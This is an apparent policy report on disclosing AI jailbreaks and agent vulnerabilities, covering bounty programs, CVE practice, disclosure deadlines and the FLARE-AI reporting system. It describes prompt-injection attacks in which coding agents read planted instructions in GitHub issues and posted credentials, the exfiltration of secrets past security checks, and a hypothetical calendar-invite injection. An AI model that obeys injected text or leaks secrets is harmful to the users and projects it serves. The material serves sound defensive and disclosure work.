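In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a better scale would solve only part of the problem. They counted only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, with any concrete route for reporting a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper works at MATS Research, an AI safety research nonprofit, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several leading developers.

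In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed one of the others, xAI (now SpaceXAI), about a universal jailbreak, using the address the company gives for model problems. He attached redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The essay suggests that companies may avoid acknowledging reports because a record of a known risk could help someone sue them for negligence. That is plausible, but understaffing could also explain the lack of a further reply.

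Google argues that bounties are the wrong tool for content problems, because these need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" to fix. It asks users to report them inside the product instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and could mark an answer as unsafe, but they couldn't describe the method that produced it and received no acknowledgement. They also dispute that fixes take so long, since some techniques let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Fable 5 case partly supports each side. Anthropic blocked one technique in under three weeks, but the fix caused more false alarms, and Anthropic still thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. Google's reason explains why it might not want to pay for every jailbreak, but not why a researcher with a serious one should have nowhere to describe it.

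OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that yield information about biological weapons. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Researchers must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which lets them say that the program exists and that they take part in it, but forbids them to disclose any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even one the company has fixed. Anthropic may use, share and publish whatever they submit. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

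Some of this secrecy is justified. Anthropic gives participants a set of harmful biology questions, and neither the questions nor a model's correct answers should circulate. A jailbreak that one company has fixed may also still work on another company's model, which is a reason both to limit publication and to warn the other company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the agreements do not clearly allow such warnings. The two propose keeping dangerous answers and full prompts confidential, letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and making exceptions for governments and other affected developers.

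They also object to the grading. Anthropic pays according to an internal rubric and at its sole discretion. In Gleave's experience, developers listen to his organization but dispute the severity of what it finds. A company that advertises how well its model withstood outside testers has an interest in low grades. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want rubrics detailed enough for an expert to apply, appeals to an independent expert, and published statistics that include any decision by a company's leaders to overrule that expert. A full biology rubric might reveal which details matter to an attacker, so some of it may have to stay private. The CJS draft shows that a company can at least publish its criteria.

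Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which it announced as the recall ended, addresses several of these objections. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. But the program pays nothing, and Anthropic reviews the reports itself.

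Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programs to outside pressure after the recall, and think the severity of the risk has little to do with it. The subject matter may explain part of it, since defenders can patch a vulnerability once they learn of it but can't patch a published weapon recipe. That justifies tighter control over the biology program's questions and answers, but it is a weaker reason to stop a researcher from saying, after the fix, that the safeguards failed and how long the repair took.

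## When is a flaw in an AI product fixed, and who is told?

Anthropic responded to Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 by adding a new classifier. The model itself may be as likely to help an attacker as before. The jailbreak is fixed in the sense that the classifier protects people who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's service, for as long as it recognizes the technique. If Anthropic had released the weights for download, the classifier would not have affected copies on other people's computers.

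### What a fix changes and what it leaves

A company can repair an AI product at several points, and each repair leaves something exposed.

| Remedy | What the company changes | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Input or output filter | A separate program blocks suspect requests or answers | Wordings the filter misses, and any copy of the model that runs without it |
| Changed instructions | The standing text that tells the model how to behave | The model may still follow an attacker's text, and it keeps the same tools |
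| Fewer permissions | The tools and data an agent can reach | Whatever an attacker can do with the remaining tools |
| Further training | The weights | Attacks unlike the training examples, and every earlier copy of the weights |
| New version | The model or tool on offer | Customers who stay on the old version, and models that others built from it |
| Withdrawal | The company stops offering the product | Downloaded copies, which keep working |

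The AI security company Mindgard reports flaws to the makers of other products. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* accepts filters, rewritten instructions and changes to how a product retrieves data as possible fixes, and judges them by how well they hold up. If a simple rewording of the attack gets past the fix, Mindgard may keep the case open. This test is sensible but laborious. Showing that an attack now succeeds less than 1% of the time takes hundreds of runs in which it never succeeds, and those runs cover only the wordings someone thought to try.

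Many customers pin their product to one version of a model or tool until they decide to change, because an update can break things that work. When the AI company runs the model, it can put a filter in front of every version or switch off the old ones. When the customer runs the tool or the weights, the company can only publish a replacement and hope the customer hears about it. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, which is a bigger problem for jailbreaks than for other flaws, because the attacker is the user and has good reason to keep the unrepaired copy.

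### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published "Comment and Control", a prompt injection that worked on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. All three agents run on GitHub Actions, which starts automated jobs when something happens in a software project. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks proposed changes for vulnerabilities. Google's Gemini CLI Action works on issues, which are problem reports filed with a project. GitHub's Copilot Agent writes code to resolve issues that a developer assigns to it.

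Each agent had to read text from strangers while running on a machine that held the project's credentials, the keys and tokens that let a program log in to other services. Guan placed instructions in the text, and the agents followed them and posted the credentials on GitHub, where the attacker could collect them. Guan started with Anthropic's tool, then tested the other two with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, according to his own account in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026).

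With Anthropic's and Google's tools, the attacker only had to submit the text. With Copilot, a developer had to assign the issue to the agent, but GitHub's normal view of the page hid the instructions. GitHub limits the danger by withholding a project's secrets, by default, from jobs that an outsider's proposed change triggers, but some projects override this setting.

Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025. The company asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens, confirmed that it could, raised the CVSS score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid $100 in November, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. It told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", blocked the one command he had used to find the credentials, and added security advice to the documentation. Guan objected that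 other commands would return the same information, and that a code-review agent should get only the tools it needs. He did not attempt a full bypass after the fix, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, so his claim that the attack still works in principle is plausible but untested.

The $100 payment looks small for a flaw scored 9.4. Under its bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic pays $100 for reports that lead to new warnings in the documentation, and it ranks flaws in its GitHub Actions below those in its core products unless the finder can show an effect on the core products. The payment predates those rules, but similar reasoning may explain the amount.

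Google paid $1,337. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's fix was to add "guardrail prompts", extra instructions about what the model should watch out for, while the agent kept the same tools. His attack had overridden the existing safety instructions, so adding more instructions is a weak remedy.

GitHub at first closed the report, calling the matter a known issue and saying its staff could not reproduce it. Guan then found a filter in the agent's code meant to keep credentials away from the commands the agent runs, which showed that GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of exposure. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It described the exposure as a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring ways to restrict it further. GitHub may well have known about the limitation, but its customers could not plan around it until someone told them.

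When Guan went public, about six months after his first report, none of the three companies had issued a CVE number or an advisory. The Next Web partly attributes this to the lack of an established way to disclose flaws in AI agents, for which fixes are partial at best. That explanation is fair for prompt injection in general, but Anthropic had blocked a particular command in a particular release of its tool, which is the kind of change advisories exist to announce. Anyone pinned to an earlier release was still running the agent without the block.

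### Three patches and a CVE number

Elad Meged, a researcher at Novee Security, attacked the coding agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex in their makers' own GitHub code repositories. He kept the default settings, so the flaws could not be blamed on a customer's careless setup. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reported that he disclosed the results in late July 2026 and presented the full attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August. Meged found the same kind of mistake in all three agents. The software around the model marked something as safe at one stage, and a later stage gave it more power than the first had allowed for.

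Claude Code's version for GitHub Actions put commands through 23 security checks. Meged got past them because the checks treated some text as harmless, but another program later treated it as the location of a program to run. Anthropic patched this, and he found a second way in. After Anthropic removed the agent's ability to run system commands, he got secrets out through read commands that need no approval, and finally through Hugging Face's public download counters. Cutting an agent's permissions is probably the most dependable of the remedies, since it limits the damage even when the model is fooled. But most engineers wouldn't think of a download counter as a way to send data, and Anthropic had to learn about it from Meged's demonstration.

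Anthropic issued several patches before it assigned CVE-2026-54316, according to Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*. Google rated its flaw 10.0 and redesigned how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when it runs unattended. The redesign went much further than the guardrail prompts and was a breaking change, so some existing set-ups stop working until their owners adjust them.

When a company fixes a flaw in its own repository, the same flaw can remain in other organizations' repositories. OpenAI's repository ran Codex in two stages that shared a workspace. An attacker could use the first stage to write to an instruction file that the second stage, which had greater privileges, then followed. OpenAI split the stages into separate jobs and documented the file as untrusted input. Witts reports that the companies have patched all the vulnerabilities, but Underhill adds that organizations with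 similar multi-stage jobs may still be vulnerable. Underhill lists a CVE number only for Anthropic's flaw.

### When does a hosted product get a CVE record?

OpenAI can assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products, and whether it does so depends largely on who has to install the fix. In a November 2025 policy, OpenAI (2025) says it will generally assign numbers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, including when users must act, but generally not to faults on its own servers. The vulnerability must be exploitable and important, and someone outside the company must have reported it. Misconfigurations do not get numbers, and the policy does not cover jailbreaks, hallucinations or ways around usage policies. The Secure by Design pledge also takes into account whether customers have to act.

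When an AI company repairs a leak on its own servers, a bank that rents the model has no version to look up and nothing to install, so a CVE record would be of little use to it. With a coding agent, the model runs on the company's servers, but the tool that carries out its commands runs in the customer's job, often from a release the customer picked. The flaws Guan found in Anthropic's and Google's tools would probably have met OpenAI's test for a CVE number. GitHub's Copilot Agent is closer to a hosted service, which makes GitHub's decision easier to defend. OpenAI's own flaw in Codex looks more like a misconfiguration of its workflow, which the policy excludes, although other organizations may have copied the same setup.

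The weakness in the rule is that a repair on the server prevents new thefts but doesn't undo earlier ones. A customer whose keys leaked last month still has to replace them and check what the thief did with them. The company has to tell affected customers this, in an advisory or in direct messages, but it doesn't need a CVE record to do so. If it can't tell which customers were affected, it has to disclose the problem publicly.

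Security teams depend on CVE records for software that customers install, because their scanners look for CVE numbers and nobody can read the documentation of thousands of programs. The Next Web points out that without an advisory, the team also has no document to track. A new paragraph in Anthropic's documentation would mostly reach people setting up the tool for the first time.

Companies do issue CVE records for other flaws in agents. The security firm Expel was tracking 50 associated with Claude, and found that all the exposure was in agent tools such as Claude Code. One of the records has a 2025 number and a matching advisory from Anthropic. NVIDIA likewise recommends CVE records for applications but not for the model. By that standard, the flaw Guan reported was an ordinary candidate for a CVE record.

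### Ninety days, then sixty, then thirty

A maker with no outside deadline can take as long as it likes to fix a flaw. From 2021, Google's Project Zero used a rule called "90+30", which its *90+30 policy* explains with example dates. The maker had 90 days to release a patch. If it met the deadline, Project Zero waited 30 days after the patch before publishing details, so that users had time to install it. For example, if the maker released a patch on day 83, Project Zero published on day 113. A maker that was nearly done could ask for a 14-day grace period.

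Makers could usually fix a flaw within 90 days. Project Zero (2019) counted 1,927 issues since it introduced its 14-day grace period in February 2015. Makers fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period, and Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch.

On November 13, 2026, Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days and the grace period. It now publishes a flaw's details 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the maker has fixed it. The limit falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027 and to 30 days on January 3, 2028 (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). Under the 90-day limit, if a patch comes out on day 83, users have one week to install it before the details are published. Project Zero will still make exceptions for vulnerabilities that attackers are already using or that others have published, and it will publish early if the maker asks.

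One reason for the change is that AI tools have made it more likely that several people find the same flaw, and have let attackers work backwards from a patch to the flaw almost immediately. A month of silence after the patch therefore gives users a false sense of secrecy. Another reason is that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

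Makers persuaded Project Zero to shorten the limit in steps. They warned that a sudden cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, lead staff to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before worse ones, and cause some companies to give up on a deadline they could not meet. The evidence so far is mixed. Silvanovich wrote on X that volunteer-run projects had fixed every bug Project Zero reported to them in 2026 in less than 30 days, except for one that took 31, ITPro reported. Anthropic, which reports far more flaws, had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects by November 2 and knew of patches for 629, according to its public dashboard. Many of those reports may have been recent, but one patch for every eight reports suggests that the number of reports strains maintainers more than any single deadline does.

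Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines three days after Project Zero did. For vulnerabilities it reports from January 1, 2027, the deadline drops from 90 days to 30 if the severity is high or critical, and to 45 for the rest, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). It will turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply instead of 30. After a patch, it will withhold full technical details for 30 days instead of 45. The deadline for vulnerabilities already being exploited stays at seven days.

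Project Zero deliberately ignores severity, reasoning that it affects how much harm a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic's scheme depends on severity, and Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view when they disagree about it. A maintainer can therefore gain 15 days by arguing that a high-severity flaw is a medium one.

Anthropic has been slow to enforce its existing 90-day deadline. Earlier in 2026 VulnCheck noticed ten findings that had passed it and were still unpublished. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious vulnerabilities were overdue and gave their maintainers 30 more days. The extension was lenient toward maintainers, and shows how a finder's deadline can slip when the finder would rather not publish.

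### A rule for other people's software

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets rules for Anthropic as a finder of vulnerabilities and a time limit for the makers it reports them to. The policy does not generally cover reports that outsiders make to Anthropic. Anthropic's bounty rules govern many of those reports but set no deadline for repairs. Under these rules, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, evaluate it promptly and repair confirmed vulnerabilities "to the extent feasible".

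A researcher who held Anthropic to 30 days would risk losing the safe harbor, which covers only those who follow the rules, including the one about waiting for written confirmation. Anthropic may usually confirm quickly, but it controls the date, an arrangement that its policy for other makers avoids.

OpenAI sets no fixed deadline for disclosure, whether it receives a report or makes one. It asks researchers who report flaws to it to keep them confidential until it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation, and to agree on a disclosure date after that. For flaws it finds in other makers' software, OpenAI announced in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025) that it would leave timelines open-ended by default, because it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take more time and collaboration to fix.

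OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (version of September 22, 2025) does not commit the company to "strict publication timelines", and OpenAI will usually wait for consent from the maker of the flawed product before publishing. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the maker does not answer or has not acted with appropriate diligence, or if the public interest requires it. These exceptions allow OpenAI to be as strict as Project Zero, but a maker cannot tell in advance how long it has before OpenAI publishes.

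OpenAI, Project Zero and Anthropic all expected AI to find many more flaws, but OpenAI's rules were the opposite of the other two's. OpenAI focused on how long a repair takes, while Project Zero and Anthropic focused on how long a flaw stays secret. By November 2026, Anthropic was seeing a rising rate of rediscovery in its own work. If other people will soon find a flaw anyway, a long embargo mainly keeps the information from users. OpenAI wrote its policy before most of that evidence existed, so the case for leaving it unchanged has weakened.

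### A deadline for a flaw that needs retraining

When a maker asks for an extension, Mindgard's policy is to take into account the time and computing power that retraining requires, provided the maker protects users with filters or similar measures in the meantime. Extensions generally run up to 30 days, and Mindgard can renew them if the maker shows progress. The original deadline is unclear, because the policy gives it as 90 days in one passage and 30 in another.

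Anthropic built, tested and deployed its classifier for Fable 5 in under three weeks, so 30 days seems a fair limit for interim protection of a hosted model. Retraining can take longer, but users can be told that a problem exists before retraining is finished. In a trial that began in July 2025, Project Zero started publishing the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without technical details (Willis, 2025). An AI company could publish a similar notice after 30 days and add what customers should do until the new version arrives, such as removing certain tools from an agent.

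Even a short notice helps attackers, who can try thousands of wordings against a chatbot once they know what kind of failure to look for. But one of Project Zero's reasons for haste is weaker for hosted models, because attackers can compare old and new versions of a program on their own machines but not of a filter on a company's servers. There is therefore a reasonable case for holding back technical details about hosted models until the retrained version is out, up to the old limit of 90 days. Others could still discover the flaw independently, so the extra time should end if the filter fails before then.

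A fixed date also avoids an argument about whether the filter counts as a fix. Silvanovich writes that this question has always been hard for code that makers do not ship to users, and that Project Zero often had to write to a maker several times to settle it. Project Zero will keep tracking repairs and will say if a flaw remains open, but the answer no longer changes the date. Some remedies, such as cleaning a poisoned dataset and retraining a large model from scratch, may not fit any standard limit. Both Project Zero and Anthropic leave room for such remedies. Project Zero makes rare exceptions, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, and Anthropic negotiates a schedule when the repair means changing a technical specification.

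The order should be different for downloaded weights. The developer cannot add a filter to copies it doesn't run, and the people who run them can add one only if they know about the flaw, so they should hear about it early, while the retraining is still going on. Once the new weights are out, they need more time than users of a hosted model, because someone like the bank's contractor has to repeat the fine-tuning and test the result before the bank can switch. The prompts that trigger the flaw could stay private during that period.

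Some flaws, including prompt injection in general, have no foreseeable fix. An embargo on such a flaw is useful only for as long as it takes to write good advice. GitHub already knew about its "architectural limitation" when Guan reported it, and developers could have stopped assigning strangers' issues to Copilot as soon as GitHub warned them.

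## How can one report reach every developer affected?

Aonan Guan learned that his attack worked on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub by testing it on all three, and he had to report it to each company. If he had stopped after the first, the other two might not have learned of it until a thief used it.

### Why a flaw carries over

SGLang had the same flaw as vLLM because its developers had copied the code. Models can also share a flaw without sharing code. Developers train on much of the same public text, so one planted web page can reach several of them. They also use similar training methods, which leave similar weaknesses. A company that builds on someone else's model inherits any flaws in its weights. Longpre and Appel call such flaws transferable. They add that companies often put general-purpose models into products without the public's knowledge, so it is hard to list everyone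 a flaw affects.

But an attack on one model doesn't always work on others. In July 2026 FAR.AI, the testing organization that Gleave runs, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, but less than $300 was enough to break either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards, consisting only of defenses that some developers already use. Companies with weaker safeguards could therefore learn from their rivals' defenses as well as from reports of flaws.

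Companies have little commercial reason to share flaw reports with rivals. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same vulnerability. The finder therefore has to report the flaw to each developer separately. Reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling in forms, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Some researchers instead post the flaw on social media, where developers and attackers can see it at the same time.

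### A standard report and someone to route it

In 2025 Longpre, Appel and 32 coauthors proposed a standard AI Flaw Report. It would identify the system, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it, list the policies it violates and include tags that help the recipient set priorities. For a flaw in a model's output, the report would also state how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. The DEF CON judges kept asking for this kind of evidence, which is also useful to other developers. If an attack worked in 11 of 50 runs on one company's assistant, a rival can run the same attack 50 times on its own assistant to see whether that assistant is about as vulnerable.

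Under the proposal, companies would also publish rules of engagement stating what testers may do, and accept reports about safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Many companies offer only an email address for reports. Longpre and Appel want an interface that lets people report anonymously and still talk to the company while it reproduces and repairs the flaw.

A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone who could act on it, including data suppliers, model developers, hosting sites, app makers and government agencies. It would inform the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of the delay and help settle requests for more time. It would also be responsible for finding out who uses an affected model, though some users, such as a bank running a contractor's fine-tuned copy, might not appear on any list.

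The team planned a prototype website for the reports and was in talks about piloting the center, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The website now exists.

### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is a free, open-source website that opened on July 1, 2026. Anyone can use it to write one report and address it to several organizations. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues prepared for it by comparing 12 existing reporting systems from AI companies, coordinators such as CERT/CC and CISA, and public databases.

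Only three of the 12 reporting systems let reporters stay anonymous. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight had a stated process for sharing reports with other organizations, though that is little evidence of how often anyone shares a report. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd was the shortest, with seven fields, and MITRE's form for AI incidents was the longest, with 53.

Long forms discourage reporters, but short ones often omit questions the company needs answered. For example, people use several versions of Anthropic's Claude, through its website, its API, and other companies' products such as Cursor. Most forms asked only for the model's name, which doesn't identify the version or product where the reporter found the flaw. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the flaw was already public, which recipients consider critical in deciding what to handle first.

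Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, and the rest included coordinators, database staff and child-safety specialists. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had already found. In general, people who report flaws wanted fewer questions, while recipients wanted more.

The team changed the form in response to several comments. It renamed the "policy violations" field "potential policy violations" because the original label sounded like an admission by the reporter. Academics pointed out that a chatbot's habit of flattering users might do little harm to one person but a great deal across a population, so the form now rates harm to individuals and to society separately.

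The finished form has eight steps and up to 30 fields, of which six are required. To keep it manageable, a question appears only when earlier answers make it relevant. Suppose a researcher hides an instruction in a calendar invitation, causing AI assistants that read it to forward the user's private email to her test address. She tries it 50 times on each of three companies' assistants. It works 11 times on the first, three times on the second and never on the third.

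In the first step, she answers three yes-or-no questions. She answers no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, because she used only her own accounts, and yes to whether someone with bad intent could use it. She also answers no to whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to that question would have stopped the form and directed her to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Her answers make this a vulnerability report, so the form adds questions about the attacker, such as what access one would need. If the assistants had merely tended to misaddress email, with no attacker involved, the form would have skipped those questions and treated the flaw as a hazard.

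In the second step she names the affected systems and can give her contact details. The form then shows the relevant policies of the companies she selected. The later steps cover the type of harm, how to reproduce the attack, her evidence, and whether and when she intends to publish. She can also add her success rates. She has good reason to include the third company, because 50 failed attempts don't rule out a success rate like the one she saw on the second assistant.

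In the last step, she downloads the report as a structured file that other organizations' software can read. The form suggests recipients based on her answers, probably the three companies, CERT/CC and one or more databases, and she can change the selection. She would still have to deliver most copies herself, because at launch FLARE-AI could send reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them.

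Who receives the report also depends on what the reporter thinks to enter in the form. The paper's sample report describes an attack that recovered part of the weights of OpenAI models by combining two settings that OpenAI offered to programmers. Its disclosure plan lists only OpenAI and a general flaw database, although any other company that offered the same settings had reason to check its own service. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data to future work.

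FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to handle cases. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff review the report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected developers and with companies that build on their products. They can also issue CVE numbers and Vulnerability Notes. This arrangement is the closest yet to the coordination center proposed in 2025. But CERT/CC turns down many cases, and it cannot force a developer to respond, as the SGLang case showed. Its tools are also better suited to the calendar attack than to a biased hiring model.

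It is unclear whether anyone relies on FLARE-AI. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that it was at an early stage and depended on developers choosing to take part. No usage figures appear to be public, and no company seems to have announced since the launch that it accepts these reports. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI advised on the design, but that commits them to little. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas*, an Argentine news report, notes that the site will have to filter out irrelevant reports and needs the backing of bodies with enough authority to validate cases. It adds that a US bill would have the standards institute NIST keep a central database of AI flaws.

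### Other ways to spread the word

Public databases let developers learn from one another's failures. The AI Incident Database, which collects reported harms, held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to figures cited by Krawczyk and colleagues. They found that entries nearly always give basic facts such as the date and the company involved, but volunteers label the cause and type of harm inconsistently. A developer searching for one kind of failure would therefore miss many cases. Because entries are public, a database is also the wrong place to report a flaw that attackers can still exploit.

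The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit, offers its members a private channel. Those members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share information on vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks and data poisoning), threats to their models, and dangerous capabilities, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Members may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing their own models.

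The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, but gives no numbers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had found it unclear how the agreement was being implemented and used. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the channel heavily and publish how much they use it.

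SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is not a member of the Forum, and neither are the Chinese developers. Outside researchers cannot submit reports to it. Membership doesn't guarantee strong safeguards, since Google is a member and the safeguards on its Gemini 3.1 Pro broke in FAR.AI's test, as Grok's did. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers. In November 2026 it also proposed a common rating system for jailbreaks (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The ratings could help members decide which of one another's reports to read first.

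Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports year-round from people whose identities it had checked. It would grade the reports by one rubric, somewhat like the expert panel in Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, then alert every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Developers would pay for the bounties, and the clearinghouse would publish the number and severity of each model's jailbreaks and how long the fixes took. These figures would let outsiders compare companies, which neither FLARE-AI nor the Forum makes possible.

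Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, argued in June 2026 that governments should strengthen existing channels because building on trusted relationships is faster than setting up new institutions (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He is probably right about speed, but the relationships he means are mostly among companies and governments, so outside finders would still be excluded.

Others have begun work on clearinghouses. In August, more than 120 organizations in an NVIDIA-led alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, where companies would confidentially report security incidents and near misses. The proposal is still a draft. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* quotes the security specialist Jacob Krell, who expects near misses to be the most valuable part because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never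 makes the news. The US government's Gold Eagle program, launched in July, is also meant to produce a clearinghouse, but for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure, and nothing suggests it will accept reports of jailbreaks.

### Secrecy, legal risk and duplicates

| Route | Who sees an unfixed flaw | Main legal worry | Who sorts out duplicates | What a thief could take |
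|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public database | Everyone | Naming a company that disputes the harm | Editors, who group reports by incident | Little that isn't public |
| Forum agreement | Member companies | Competition law and duties to report to regulators | Members | Jailbreak collections from several companies |
| FLARE-AI | Recipients the reporter picks | The reporter may have broken each company's terms | Each recipient separately | Copies held by recipients |
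| Clearinghouse | Affected developers and governments | All of the above | One team | Every open report |

Companies worry about the law partly because competition rules limit what rivals may tell each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum and their lawyers spent about a year defining what they could share. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on those limits, and on when the public could demand to see what a company had voluntarily told the government. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report to regulators. That concern is reasonable, but an overly broad exemption would let a company avoid reporting a real incident by telling its competitors first.

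Reporters take on more legal risk with each recipient. If the calendar researcher writes to three companies, all three learn that she attacked their products, and a safe harbor from one doesn't bind the others. FLARE-AI lets her withhold her name, but anonymity makes follow-up questions difficult. If she found the flaw while working under a bounty's confidentiality agreement, the agreement may bar her from using any of these routes.

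FLARE-AI saves the reporter from writing the same report many times, but each recipient still has to assess it. Maintainers of ordinary software already struggle with this work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, described the kernel's private security mailing list in May 2026 as "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same vulnerabilities. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from receiving about nine security messages a month to roughly 70.

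Reports about models are harder to match than reports about code, because two prompts with different wording may exploit the same weakness. Security researchers advised the FLARE-AI team to compare reports by meaning. But FLARE-AI keeps no copies of reports by default, so it has nothing to compare a new one with. A clearinghouse that kept reports could recognize when several companies had received reports of the same technique.

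FLARE-AI stores nothing because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. The danger may be greater than with ordinary software, since a thief often has to write code to exploit a software vulnerability, while a stolen jailbreak may be text that is ready to paste. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but their design shifts it to the recipients, because a report sent to 12 organizations could leak from any of them. They want developers to get the full report and databases to get only the public details. A clearinghouse could limit the damage from a breach by deleting working prompts once the developers have them and keeping a short description for spotting duplicates.

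Developers who share a flaw will fix it at different speeds. If the embargo ends when the first company is ready, attackers learn about a technique that still works against the others. If it lasts until every company is ready, the slowest one, which has little reason to hurry, decides when everyone else's users hear about the flaw. Setting a publication deadline in advance, like CERT/CC's 45 days, prevents any single company from controlling the timing. The working prompts can stay private after that.

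## What does the Secure by Design pledge cover in machine learning, and what does it omit?

A report that reaches every affected developer does little good if one of them has no process for handling it. In its 2024 Secure by Design pledge, CISA asked software makers to commit to such a process, along with other security improvements. CISA wrote the pledge for ordinary software, and its seven goals don't mention AI. But several signers sell AI models, and their commitments also cover those products, at least when organizations buy them.

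### What a signer promises

CISA launched its first Secure by Design pledge in September 2023 with six makers of school software, according to THE Journal's *CISA Launches Secure by Design Pledge with 6 Ed Tech Vendors* (2023). It launched a broader pledge on May 8, 2024, with 68 signers. The broader pledge covers enterprise software, meaning products for organizations, whether installed or used online.

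Under CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, a company makes "a good-faith effort" to work toward the seven goals in the year after it signs. If it makes measurable progress on a goal, it should publish how it did so. If it doesn't, CISA encourages it to tell the agency what it tried and what got in the way. Signers decide how to pursue each goal, and may start with a few products and publish a plan for the rest. An AI company could therefore improve its billing website first and leave its models for later.

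The pledge is not legally binding, and CISA "does not enforce nor verify adherence" to it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA had wanted firmer commitments, but industry executives pushed back because they thought the agency was trying to regulate software by other means.

Jack Cable, an adviser who helped lead the program, said in The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that CISA would not remove idle companies from the list because it wanted customers to see who had signed and then published nothing. He also planned to have a civil-society organization judge the signers' progress, because CISA did not want to both convene the pledge and judge it. No such review appears to have come out.

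### Who signed, and is the program still active?

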